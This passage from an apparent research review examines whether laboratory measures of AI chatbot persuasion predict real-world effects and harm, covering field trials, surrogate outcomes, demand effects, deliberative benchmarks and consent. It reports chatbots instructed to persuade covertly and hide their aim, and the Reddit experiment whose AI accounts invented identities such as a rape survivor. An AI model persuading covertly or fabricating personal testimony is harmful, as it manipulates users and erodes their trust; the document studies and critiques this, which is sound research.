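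| When users raised the policy | Effect of each covert exchange (standard deviations) | Share of the open conversation's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every user, every week | 0.008 | 2% |
| Every user, once in the eight weeks | 0.065 | 18% |
| One user in five, once in the eight weeks | 0.33 | 91% |

Covert persuasion hardly works if the first row is right, but if the last row is right, it works almost as well as an open conversation and few people were exposed to it. In that case, an operator could get a much larger effect by choosing a subject that users discuss every day, or by having the chatbot raise the policy itself.

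Chance error also matters when an effect is this close to zero. If the three groups were equal in size and starting attitudes accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final attitudes, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. The upper end is a quarter of the open conversation's effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large average shift from covert arguments on this one policy, but weak evidence for any exact estimate of how much lab effects shrink in ordinary use.

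The comparison group also used a chatbot, which presumably answered questions about the policy too, so the experiment measures what covert persuasion adds to an ordinary assistant. If the assistant's usual answers already shift people's views, both groups would shift, and the difference between them would not show that effect.

### Older experiments on campaigns

Political scientists had compared survey results with field results long before chatbots. To justify the 99% discount, Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in US general elections.

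The 49 experiments concern a particularly difficult task, so their estimate of zero doesn't mean that every laboratory effect, however large, would disappear in ordinary use. By the end of a general election, most voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard a good deal about both candidates, but many of these voters may never have thought about tuition fees for immigrants. Moving from a survey about tuition to a vote for president changes the outcome as well as the setting, so we can't use the zero to estimate how much an effect on tuition attitudes would shrink.

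Longer conversations have done better in the field. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that door-to-door canvassing durably reduced prejudice against transgender people, and in 2020 they reported three more field experiments in which conversations reduced exclusionary attitudes. Canvassing is closer to a chatbot conversation than a television advertisement is, and Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from this research. But a canvasser on the doorstep is harder to ignore than a link on a phone, so these studies are better evidence of whether a message persuades people who hear it than of whether people would hear it at all.

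In 2015, Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reviewed social science experiments that researchers had run both in a laboratory and in the field. The two sets of results agreed quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A value of 1 would mean that the treatments came in the same order in both settings, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

This is encouraging for comparing treatments in a laboratory, but a rank correlation ignores the size of effects. If every treatment had lost 90% of its effect in the field, the order would have stayed the same and the correlation would have been 1. Coppock and Green also warned that researchers had chosen the pairs ad hoc and might have been more likely to publish some results than others.

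Even the ranking of persuasive models can change outside the laboratory if people are more likely to start talking to one model than another. Laboratory rankings are probably most reliable for comparing two models that would run in the same product, where people would have similar reasons to start talking to either.

### Why ordinary use could exceed the laboratory

Campaigns spend heavily on attention because they approach people who are doing something else, whereas users who ask an assistant for advice are already attentive. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Americans are turning to chatbots for election information and that chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. The article cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and about 42% of those users search for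 information with them.

That amounts to roughly a fifth of all adults, about 17 times the share of people who wrote to the chatbot after seeing the paid advertisement on Meta. Most of their searches probably have nothing to do with politics. But whoever controls a popular assistant doesn't need to buy an audience, so discounting lab effects based on campaign texts would be far too steep. Someone who asks an assistant whom to vote for may also be less decided than a survey participant whom a chatbot contradicts, and more willing to accept an answer.

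The effect also seems to persist during live elections. Tadepalli cites experiments in which AIs talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with effects several times as large as those of typical political advertisements. Researchers arranged these conversations, however, so the experiments don't show how many voters would talk with such AIs on their own.

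Assistants in ordinary use also have more information about their users than a chatbot in a survey does. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes an audit with 160 American ChatGPT users in the last four days before the midterms. Each user asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer for partisan slant. The paper concludes that ChatGPT's answers about the election depend on who is asking.

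Most laboratory experiments use a chatbot with no memory of the participant, so they don't include this kind of personalisation. It isn't clear which way this biases their results. Memory might help a model find arguments that suit a user, but tailoring added very little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An assistant might instead drift towards opinions the user is likely to favour. That would strengthen the user's existing views, which an experiment designed to measure how often people change sides would not detect.

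Repetition could matter more than memory. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that many studies have found that repetition has powerful effects, and that recent longer-term studies support the idea that media can influence attitudes and behaviour. It cites a study by the political scientists Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof of a boycott of *The Sun*, a Eurosceptic tabloid, in Merseyside, England. The boycott began after the newspaper's coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster and lasted for decades. Foos and Bischof found that it made attitudes towards the EU in Merseyside more positive than they would otherwise have been.

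An eight-week trial could not have detected an influence that built up over 30 years. The boycott also affected a whole region, so people may have been influenced by neighbours who had stopped reading the paper, as well as by no longer reading it themselves. Comparing individual chatbot users would miss the neighbours' influence. But a newspaper differs from an assistant that answers questions, and a 30-year effect can be important without being larger than the effect of a ten-minute persuasive conversation.

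The shorter trials give little sign of effects building up. Over eight weeks, Kalla's covert chatbot had far less effect than one open conversation. In Li and colleagues' electricity trial, the difference between groups mostly appeared within two weeks and then stayed about the same. If weekly effects had added up, with 80% of each message's effect carrying over from one week to the next, the difference would have reached only 36% of its eventual size after two weeks and would still have been growing after five. The later messages seem to have maintained the saving without adding much to it. But saving electricity is a habit, and effects on opinions about a political party may build up differently.

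There is even less direct evidence for the effect of attachment. Chen and colleagues call it very likely that people will find chatbots more persuasive as they form parasocial relationships with them, which are one-sided bonds like those fans feel with a celebrity. They didn't test this, since their experiments involved one conversation each. They add that keeping people in long-term use would be expensive, which is true for a campaign, but a company whose users already pay for a companion chatbot doesn't have that cost.

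Kalla's third group had used a chatbot for eight weeks before the open conversation, which moved them by 21 percentage points. In the 2026 benchmark, chatbots that people had never used before shifted views about as much on immigration and less on the minimum wage. Eight weeks of use therefore did not obviously make people much easier to persuade. Differences in issues and models may explain the similarity, however, and using a general assistant for eight weeks is very different from confiding in a companion every night.

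### One discount or several

Persuasive AI has smaller effects in ordinary use than in the laboratory because several losses compound. Some people never start a conversation, some of those who do are less attentive or less persuadable than paid participants, and some of the persuasive effect fades before it matters. Each loss depends on different factors, so an estimate of the total reduction for one product is unlikely to fit another.

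Suppose 1% of voters answer a campaign text, those who answer move half as far as laboratory participants, and 40% of the change remains after a month. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.2%, so a laboratory effect of 10 points shrinks to 0.02 points across everyone who got the text. If 20% of people ask a general assistant about the same issue, it has its full laboratory effect on them, and the change fades at the same rate, then the result is 8%, or 0.8 points. That is 40 times the effect of the text, although the laboratory effect and the rate of fading are the same.

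The share of an effect lost to fading alone varies a good deal. In the first experiment of the 2025 framework, 57% of the chatbot's effect on the average of three policy questions remained after five weeks, as did 56% of the video's. About 40% remained after one month in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and about 15% after ten months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Anyone quoting a discount should therefore give the delay it applies to.

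The evidence suggests that unsolicited political messages have a much smaller effect in ordinary use than in the laboratory, mostly because people don't engage with them. An evaluator could reasonably assume that a campaign's chatbot will move the electorate by less than a tenth of its laboratory effect. No comparable evidence supports assuming a large reduction for advice that users ask for, since lack of engagement may not be a problem there.

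### A trial that could measure the gap

Kalla's experiment compared open persuasion in a setting he arranged to covert persuasion in ordinary use. Separating the effect of the setting from the effect of the method would take two more groups, one persuaded covertly in the arranged setting and one persuaded openly in ordinary use.

| | Researchers arrange the conversation | People use the chatbot as they like |
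|---|---|---|
| **Open persuasion** | Participants must discuss the policy with a chatbot that tries to change their minds | Users get an invitation to the same conversation and can ignore it |
| **Covert persuasion** | Participants must ask an assistant about the policy, and it slips in arguments | The assistant slips in arguments only if users raise the policy |

Researchers would randomly assign people from the same user base to the four cells or to a control group with an unmodified chatbot, and measure everyone's attitudes after the same delay. In each row, dividing the right-hand effect by the left-hand effect would give a discount for that kind of persuasion. The two discounts might well differ, because a covert argument inside an answer people asked for is harder to ignore than an invitation to a debate.

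The researchers should also record when users in both groups first raise the policy. As long as the covert chatbot never steers people towards the subject, it behaves exactly like the unmodified one until that moment, so assignment can't influence who raises it. Comparing only these users across the two groups is therefore fair and gives the effect on people who encountered the arguments. If one user in five raises the policy, the effect among them is five times the average over everyone, while the chance error grows only by a factor of about 2.2. Researchers could then see which row of the earlier table is closest to the truth.

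Estimating precisely how much the effect shrinks in ordinary use would require a large trial. To measure a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations to within 0.01 either way, researchers would need about 28,000 people in the covert group and as many in the control group, assuming that starting attitudes explain as much of the variation as before. If the arranged effect was 0.36, this would put the covert effect at between about 7% and 12% of the arranged one. A developer could find that many users more easily than a university could.

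Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with perhaps a dozen policies and several models to learn whether the ratio is stable, because even a precise ratio for one policy would not show that. If the ratios clustered around 10%, evaluators could apply that figure to the next model with some confidence. If they ranged from 1% to 60%, as the experts' guesses did, the ratio for another policy could fall anywhere in that range, however many people had taken part in the earlier comparisons.

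Measuring how long-term use affects persuasion requires a separate test. Researchers could give a companion chatbot to a random half of a group of volunteers in January and to the other half in July. In July, everyone would have the same persuasive conversation with it, on a subject it had never discussed with them. If the six-month users changed their views more than the new users, attachment would be the likely reason, and laboratory studies of first conversations would understate how persuasive a companion chatbot can be.

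## Whether a change in stated belief stands for real harm

Even if a regulator knew exactly how far a companion chatbot moves its users' opinions, it would not know whether those changes lead to harm. The harms that worry regulators come later, when someone empties a savings account, refuses a vaccine or votes because of a lie. Evaluators measure opinions because they can do so within minutes and with a few thousand people. Medical researchers make similar substitutions, and some have gone badly wrong.

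### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

A surrogate outcome is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, expecting an effect on the first to predict an effect on the second. Blood pressure, for example, often stands in for strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, but Manyara, Davies and colleagues warn in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024) that such trials reveal little about harm.

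In the 1980s, cardiologists hoped that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) describes a test of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1,498 patients. The researchers enrolled only people whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so results on this surrogate measure were very good from the start. After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs had died of irregular heartbeats, compared with 16 on placebo. Deaths from all causes were 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991).

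The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed criteria for a valid surrogate in 1989. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture everything the treatment does to that outcome. *Informed decision‐making* states the second requirement formally for survival times. In simpler notation, it is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once doctors know the value of a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment she had should not change their forecast. The count of irregular beats failed this test for the heart drugs, because the drugs killed patients in some way that the count did not reflect.

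Prentice's criteria are hard to use in practice, so researchers usually look for two kinds of correlation. Patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should improve the outcome more. Blood pressure shows the second kind of correlation. Across 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure came with proportionally larger reductions in strokes and heart failure. Many surrogates show weaker correlations. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with effects on survival, and only 23% reached 0.85.

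A surrogate measure that works for one treatment may fail for another. Manyara and colleagues point out that the evidence on blood pressure comes from studies of drugs, so it doesn't establish that lowering blood pressure by operating on the kidney's nerves prevents as many strokes. Similarly, opinion ratings that predict how people respond to leaflets may not predict how they respond to a chatbot.

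### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tests whether attitude change is a good surrogate for action. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to an AI for about seven minutes, either about a neutral subject or about one of eight real petitions on matters such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the persuasive models to get a signature without revealing that aim. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

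| Effect of the persuasive conversation | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation and not to an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (about 8 pence) | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |

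The clicking result depends on a single petition, but the other results were consistent across subjects. These effects are large for a short conversation, although signing a petition takes little effort and the participants had agreed to talk.

The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures, and found no significant correlation in either experiment. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, and 0.18 in the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies.

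Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effects on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

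A likely reason is that the conversations affected different people in different ways. Attitudes moved mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Political scientists distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. An experiment in which the model always argues against the participant's existing view, like the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, cannot detect mobilisation.

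### What a missing correlation can show

A safety team that relies on attitude change could rank models or prompts in the wrong order, or miss a danger altogether. Every strategy raised petition signing by at least 16.2 points, but the one that changed support for the petition least moved it by only 0.02 standard deviations. A team that tested that strategy with only an opinion scale would have called it harmless.

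But 15 conditions and eight strategies are very few data points. If they are independent, the 95% interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderately useful relationship is possible in either experiment. Both intervals stay below 0.85, the cancer review's threshold for a high correlation, though chance error in each condition's effect makes a measured correlation weaker than the true one.

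The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to see. The experiments don't show that attitudes are irrelevant to action. A person who comes to support a petition may well be more likely to sign it, even if the strategy that persuades the most people isn't the one that produces the most signatures. On average, the persuasive conversations increased both support and signing compared with a neutral chat. Attitude change may therefore help evaluators detect that a model influences people, but it may be a poor guide to which of two influential models is worse.

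Older research on persuasion gives more support to surrogates. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions predicted behaviour especially well. This is much more evidence than two experiments provide, but it concerns messages, not models that coax someone through a series of small commitments. Asking participants what they intend to do takes almost no effort, so evaluators could at least add that question and find out whether O'Keefe's result extends to chatbots.

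### Personalised advertisements on Meta

Field data bring their own surrogates. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, had three language models write advertisements for articles in *The Guardian*, then ran the best ones for a single travel article on Meta's platforms in the UK. They ran separate tests for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. In each test, Meta divided the audience between five versions with equal budgets of €20 a day for three days:

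- an image without text
- a text written for everyone
- a text in a tone meant to suit the group
- a text with added themes meant to appeal to the group, such as nostalgia for older readers
- a text that picked out details of the article likely to interest the group

The outcome was engagement, meaning any like, share, comment or save. The researchers also showed the four texts to 800 people on Prolific, 200 for each group, and asked which they found most appealing.

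| Group | No text | For everyone | Tone | Themes | Details | Favourite in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% | For everyone |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% | For everyone |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% | For everyone |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% | Themes |

Personalisation did not reliably increase engagement. The clearest effect was that older adults engaged less with the text written in a tone meant for them, even though older people in the survey had picked it as the one their peers would like best. Women and young adults preferred the text written for everyone, but both groups engaged with it least.

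The survey's failure is slightly weaker evidence against it than it seems. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people per group, so chance alone could shift the difference between two versions by four or five points. If the versions were about equally engaging, no survey could have predicted a winner. Survey participants also compared the texts side by side, while people on Facebook or Instagram saw one version among everything else in their feed.

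Meta's delivery system makes the engagement figures harder to interpret. Meta splits the audience between the versions, but within each group its algorithm is more likely to show the advertisement to people it predicts will engage. Two versions can therefore reach different kinds of people even when the advertiser's settings are identical.

El Fraihi and colleagues measured this by running advertisements without any targeting. The audience for the image without text was 62.7% men. Adding text written in a tone for women reduced that share to 54.4%. Tone and themes meant for people over 55 cut that group's share of the audience from 14% to 8%, the opposite of the intended effect.

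Suppose that women engage with 30% of advertisements and men with 20%, whatever the text. If men made up 63% of the audience for the image alone and 54% for the version written for women, engagement would be 23.7% and 24.6%. The text would seem to work slightly better only because the algorithm had shown it to proportionally more women. El Fraihi and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, but Meta can also use people's past behaviour to choose who sees an advertisement, and outside researchers cannot see that data. The algorithm might also hide a real difference by finding receptive people for a weak advertisement.

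An advertiser may not care whether the text or its delivery produced a result, since he pays for both together. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether the text persuades people would need Meta to show each version to randomly chosen users, without optimising delivery. She would also need a better measure of persuasion than engagement. People can like a holiday advertisement without booking anything, or comment on a political one because it disgusts them. Low engagement does not prove that the advertisements failed to persuade, either.

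### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

Asking people how persuasive they found a conversation is even easier than measuring their views before and after it. *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of the research on persuasive language models is about these perceptions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had to combine studies that measured attitudes, intentions, compliance and perceived effectiveness, and it warns that perceived effectiveness may overstate how well the persuasion worked.

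People have some insight into what persuaded them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, an earlier meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, 22% of participants whose belief fell by 20 points or less criticised the AI when explaining their reaction, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell by more.

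A correlation across people between ratings and attitude change doesn't show that ratings can identify the more persuasive of two chatbots. Agreeable people might rate both chatbots highly and change their minds in both conversations, while less agreeable people do neither. Ratings would then correlate with attitude change even if everyone rated the friendlier chatbot one point higher but changed their minds more after talking to the duller one.

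With real models, users' ratings of a model may not match how much it changes their opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), Americans discussed policy with six models. They rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most of these qualities. Yet the models' effects on opinion did not differ reliably.

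Ratings of persuasiveness also did not match changes in attitude in *Sensed but Not Told*, a small experiment by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026). Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. In two of the four, the chatbot secretly or openly received data on their heart rate and pupils. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the chatbot could use such data. Participants then rated it as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved towards its position about as much as before. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, boredom or tiredness in the later conversations could explain the lower ratings. If the disclosure was the cause, a warning label could make people feel more resistant to persuasion without changing how much they are persuaded.

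Judging the transcript instead of asking the user is no safer, since Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues did not reliably predict success.

### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants who have just spent ten minutes hearing why a policy is good, and then see the same question as before, can easily guess the hypothesis being tested. If they answer so as to confirm it, the result is a demand effect, which would make a chatbot look persuasive when participants were only trying to help the researchers.

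In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers expect. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some participants what the researchers expected to find did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers had no consistent effect.

The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses an objection by a researcher named Sood that participants may have failed to give researchers the answers they wanted only because they weren't paying enough attention. If so, this reassuring result may not extend to persuasive chatbots, because a long conversation requires more attention than a survey question. The evidence on asking the same question before and after treatment is also thin. Many researchers rely on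 a 2021 paper that found little distortion from this practice, but *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that it rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

Official records offer one way to check whether participants are giving the answers they think researchers want. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which 73% of participants guessed that the researchers were studying how creators affect political attitudes. The researchers used turnout records to identify participants who claimed to have voted but had not, 28% in all. These people had shown that they would give a flattering answer, so a demand effect should have been larger among them. The estimated effects were nearly the same for them as for participants who had reported truthfully.

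Signing a real petition just to be polite is a bigger commitment, because participants have to give their names and accept emails. But the website opened from within the paid study, so some people may still have signed because they thought the researchers would like it.

### How long a change has to last

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which politeness alone would hardly explain. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgement lasted at least 14 to 16 days, but only 47 people took part in that follow-up, and nobody knows what happened to their views afterwards.

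When a changed belief fades, how much this reduces harm depends on when the person acts on it. A false belief that lasts two days can decide someone's vote if the election is tomorrow, and someone who transfers her savings during the conversation does not get them back by changing her mind later. For a belief about vaccines, the relevant date may be a medical appointment six months away. Evaluators should therefore time the follow-up to match the decision at risk, since a fixed delay of one month would fall after the election and five months before the appointment.

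### Telling good influence from bad

None of these measures distinguishes help from harm. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o shifted people's beliefs by roughly 12 points both when it talked them out of a false belief and when it talked them into one. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party cut its correction of false beliefs by 28%, although the researchers had instructed the model to be truthful. An evaluator who treats any reduction in persuasion as a gain in safety would wrongly count that message as a safeguard.

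When a question has a known answer, evaluators can record whether people move towards it. For purchases, they can ask whether people stand by their choice after learning how the system influenced them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1, then decided again after learning which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive AI, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used an ordinary search page with sponsored results. Some people may have liked the book and given it up only because they resented being tricked, but their reversal is still much closer to evidence of harm than their original choice was.

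For questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to tax wealth, Hewitt and colleagues propose judging a model's influence on people's views against deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about wealth taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

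DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific, surveyed them on some of these proposals, and randomly assigned three quarters to discuss the subject with one of six models. The rest talked to a model about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. Conversations about policy averaged ten minutes, and 44% of those participants felt they had changed their views.

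Opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, both on national policy (p = 0.02) and on rules for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The conversations about travel produced no such pattern. Deliberation in the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the AI conversations barely changed it (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which a political opponent in a discussion would be less inclined to do, but they did not test this explanation.

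They also list objections to their own standard. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, so no poll is free of bias. The idea of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. A model might also inform people better than a poll did, and it would then be wrong to penalise it for leading them to different conclusions.

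The statistical comparison can also miss bias in the model's influence. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and a model changed it by 0, +1 and +2. The correlation is perfect, even though the model left support for every proposal a point higher than deliberation did. The overall correlation would also hardly change if the model pushed strongly on just one of the 65 proposals, as a company with an interest in one law would want. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large departures from the polls one by one, especially those that benefit the model's developer.

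A good match also doesn't show how the model changed people's minds, since the model could reach the same result as a citizens' discussion by inventing statistics. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

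## Whether field tests can be run with consent and in time

To find out whether a chatbot changes what people do with their savings or how they vote, researchers would have to follow its users through ordinary life and decide what to tell them first. If they announce a test of persuasion, users will read the chatbot's arguments with suspicion and people who dislike being tested will opt out, so both the treatment and the people tested would differ from those in ordinary use. If the researchers say nothing, they experiment on people who never agreed to it, and may harm them if the chatbot is as persuasive as they fear.

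### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and chose not to disclose this. People on the forum invite others to dispute their opinions, and members award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes randomly assigning each post to one of three conditions. For every post, AI models generated 16 candidate replies and another model selected the best in a knockout tournament.

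| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community style | The post, and training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human comments, for comparison | | 3% (2–3%) |

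Personalisation made no detectable difference, much as Hackenburg and colleagues found in the laboratory. The comparison with humans is weaker, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI replies. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, and deletion could depend on how the discussion went. If every deleted post counted as a failure, and deletions were equally common in each condition, the AI's rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%, still above the human rate. But a delta records only what someone was willing to concede in public that day, and because the study was covert, the researchers couldn't ask posters a month later what they believed.

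Many of the replies also relied on invented identities and experiences. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. They coded 43% as claiming a first-person identity and 65% as appealing to personal experience. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. The experiment therefore tested AI arguments together with invented personal testimony, which an openly labelled chatbot could not use. Since the released comments don't show which condition they came from, outsiders can't work out how much the invented testimony contributed to the results.

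The moderators learned of the study in March 2025 and told the forum in April. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they said they would have refused permission if asked, because the forum bans undisclosed AI and its members come to talk to people. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

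The Reddit experiment may also have harmed people who never read an AI comment. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. This is only a partial answer, because a downloaded copy can't show how a poster would respond to a new reply. But the moderators mainly objected that any study of this kind was unethical, however well designed and whether or not another method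 existed.

Before the study began, the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands.

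The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Because of the secrecy, the evidence also lost most of its value, and it now consists of a short draft that no journal has reviewed. The committee says it will coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

Researchers can ask for consent first, but doing so reduces participation. In Foote and colleagues' Reddit experiment on toxic comments, only a few of the communities and a small share of the invited users took part.

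### How disclosure changes the effect

How much openness distorts a test depends on what researchers disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 British adults in July 2026 to discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot. The chatbot used facts to argue for the policy and was instructed to hide its aim. The researchers presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and varied only the notice on the page.

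| Notice | Increase in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim | 6.3 |

The label alone made no practical difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group could tell that they were talking to an AI. Adding the instructions to the label reduced the effect by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). That notice revealed the chatbot's position, its method and its order to conceal, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced the effect. Participants also had to stay for two rounds of conversation, whereas in a real campaign some people would read such a notice and leave.

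A vaguer notice can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or operators can prompt language models to persuade, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%) without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable additional effect.

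The size of this reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning changed by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. This is only a rough check, because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

A consent form that mentions persuasion could easily act as a warning of this kind and remove much of the effect the researchers want to measure. Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to reduce the effect much less, at least where they would have guessed anyway. Disclosure might reduce it more on a forum where members expect to meet humans.

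Evaluators should therefore test a product with the notices that its users will see. If a law or a company's own policy requires a campaign chatbot to reveal its purpose, a laboratory test without that notice could overstate the effect by a factor of two. Telling participants the purpose when asking for their consent then distorts the result very little, because real users will know it too. A propagandist won't display the notice, so a realistic test of misuse has to omit it, which forces researchers studying covert persuasion to choose between realism and candour with participants.

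### Designs that ease the conflict

Researchers can ask people to join a study without telling them everything about it. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* consented to take part without knowing whether their partner was human. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), researchers told participants after the experiment that their partner had been an AI.

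A developer could ask its users for this kind of broad consent. In January, it might ask whether they would accept undisclosed changes to how the assistant argues at some point that year, with a full debriefing afterwards. By June, most of those who agreed would probably have stopped looking for changes. The trial would estimate how covert persuasion in ordinary use affects people who agree to such studies. It would leave out those who refuse, who may be warier.

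Debriefing can bias the results if participants may then withdraw their data, since those who feel manipulated have the most reason to do so. Suppose a tenth of participants moved 30 points and the rest moved 5. The true average is 7.5 points, but if the first group withdraws, the researchers will report 5. Debriefing also comes too late for anyone who has already acted on the AI's persuasion. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes cases, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

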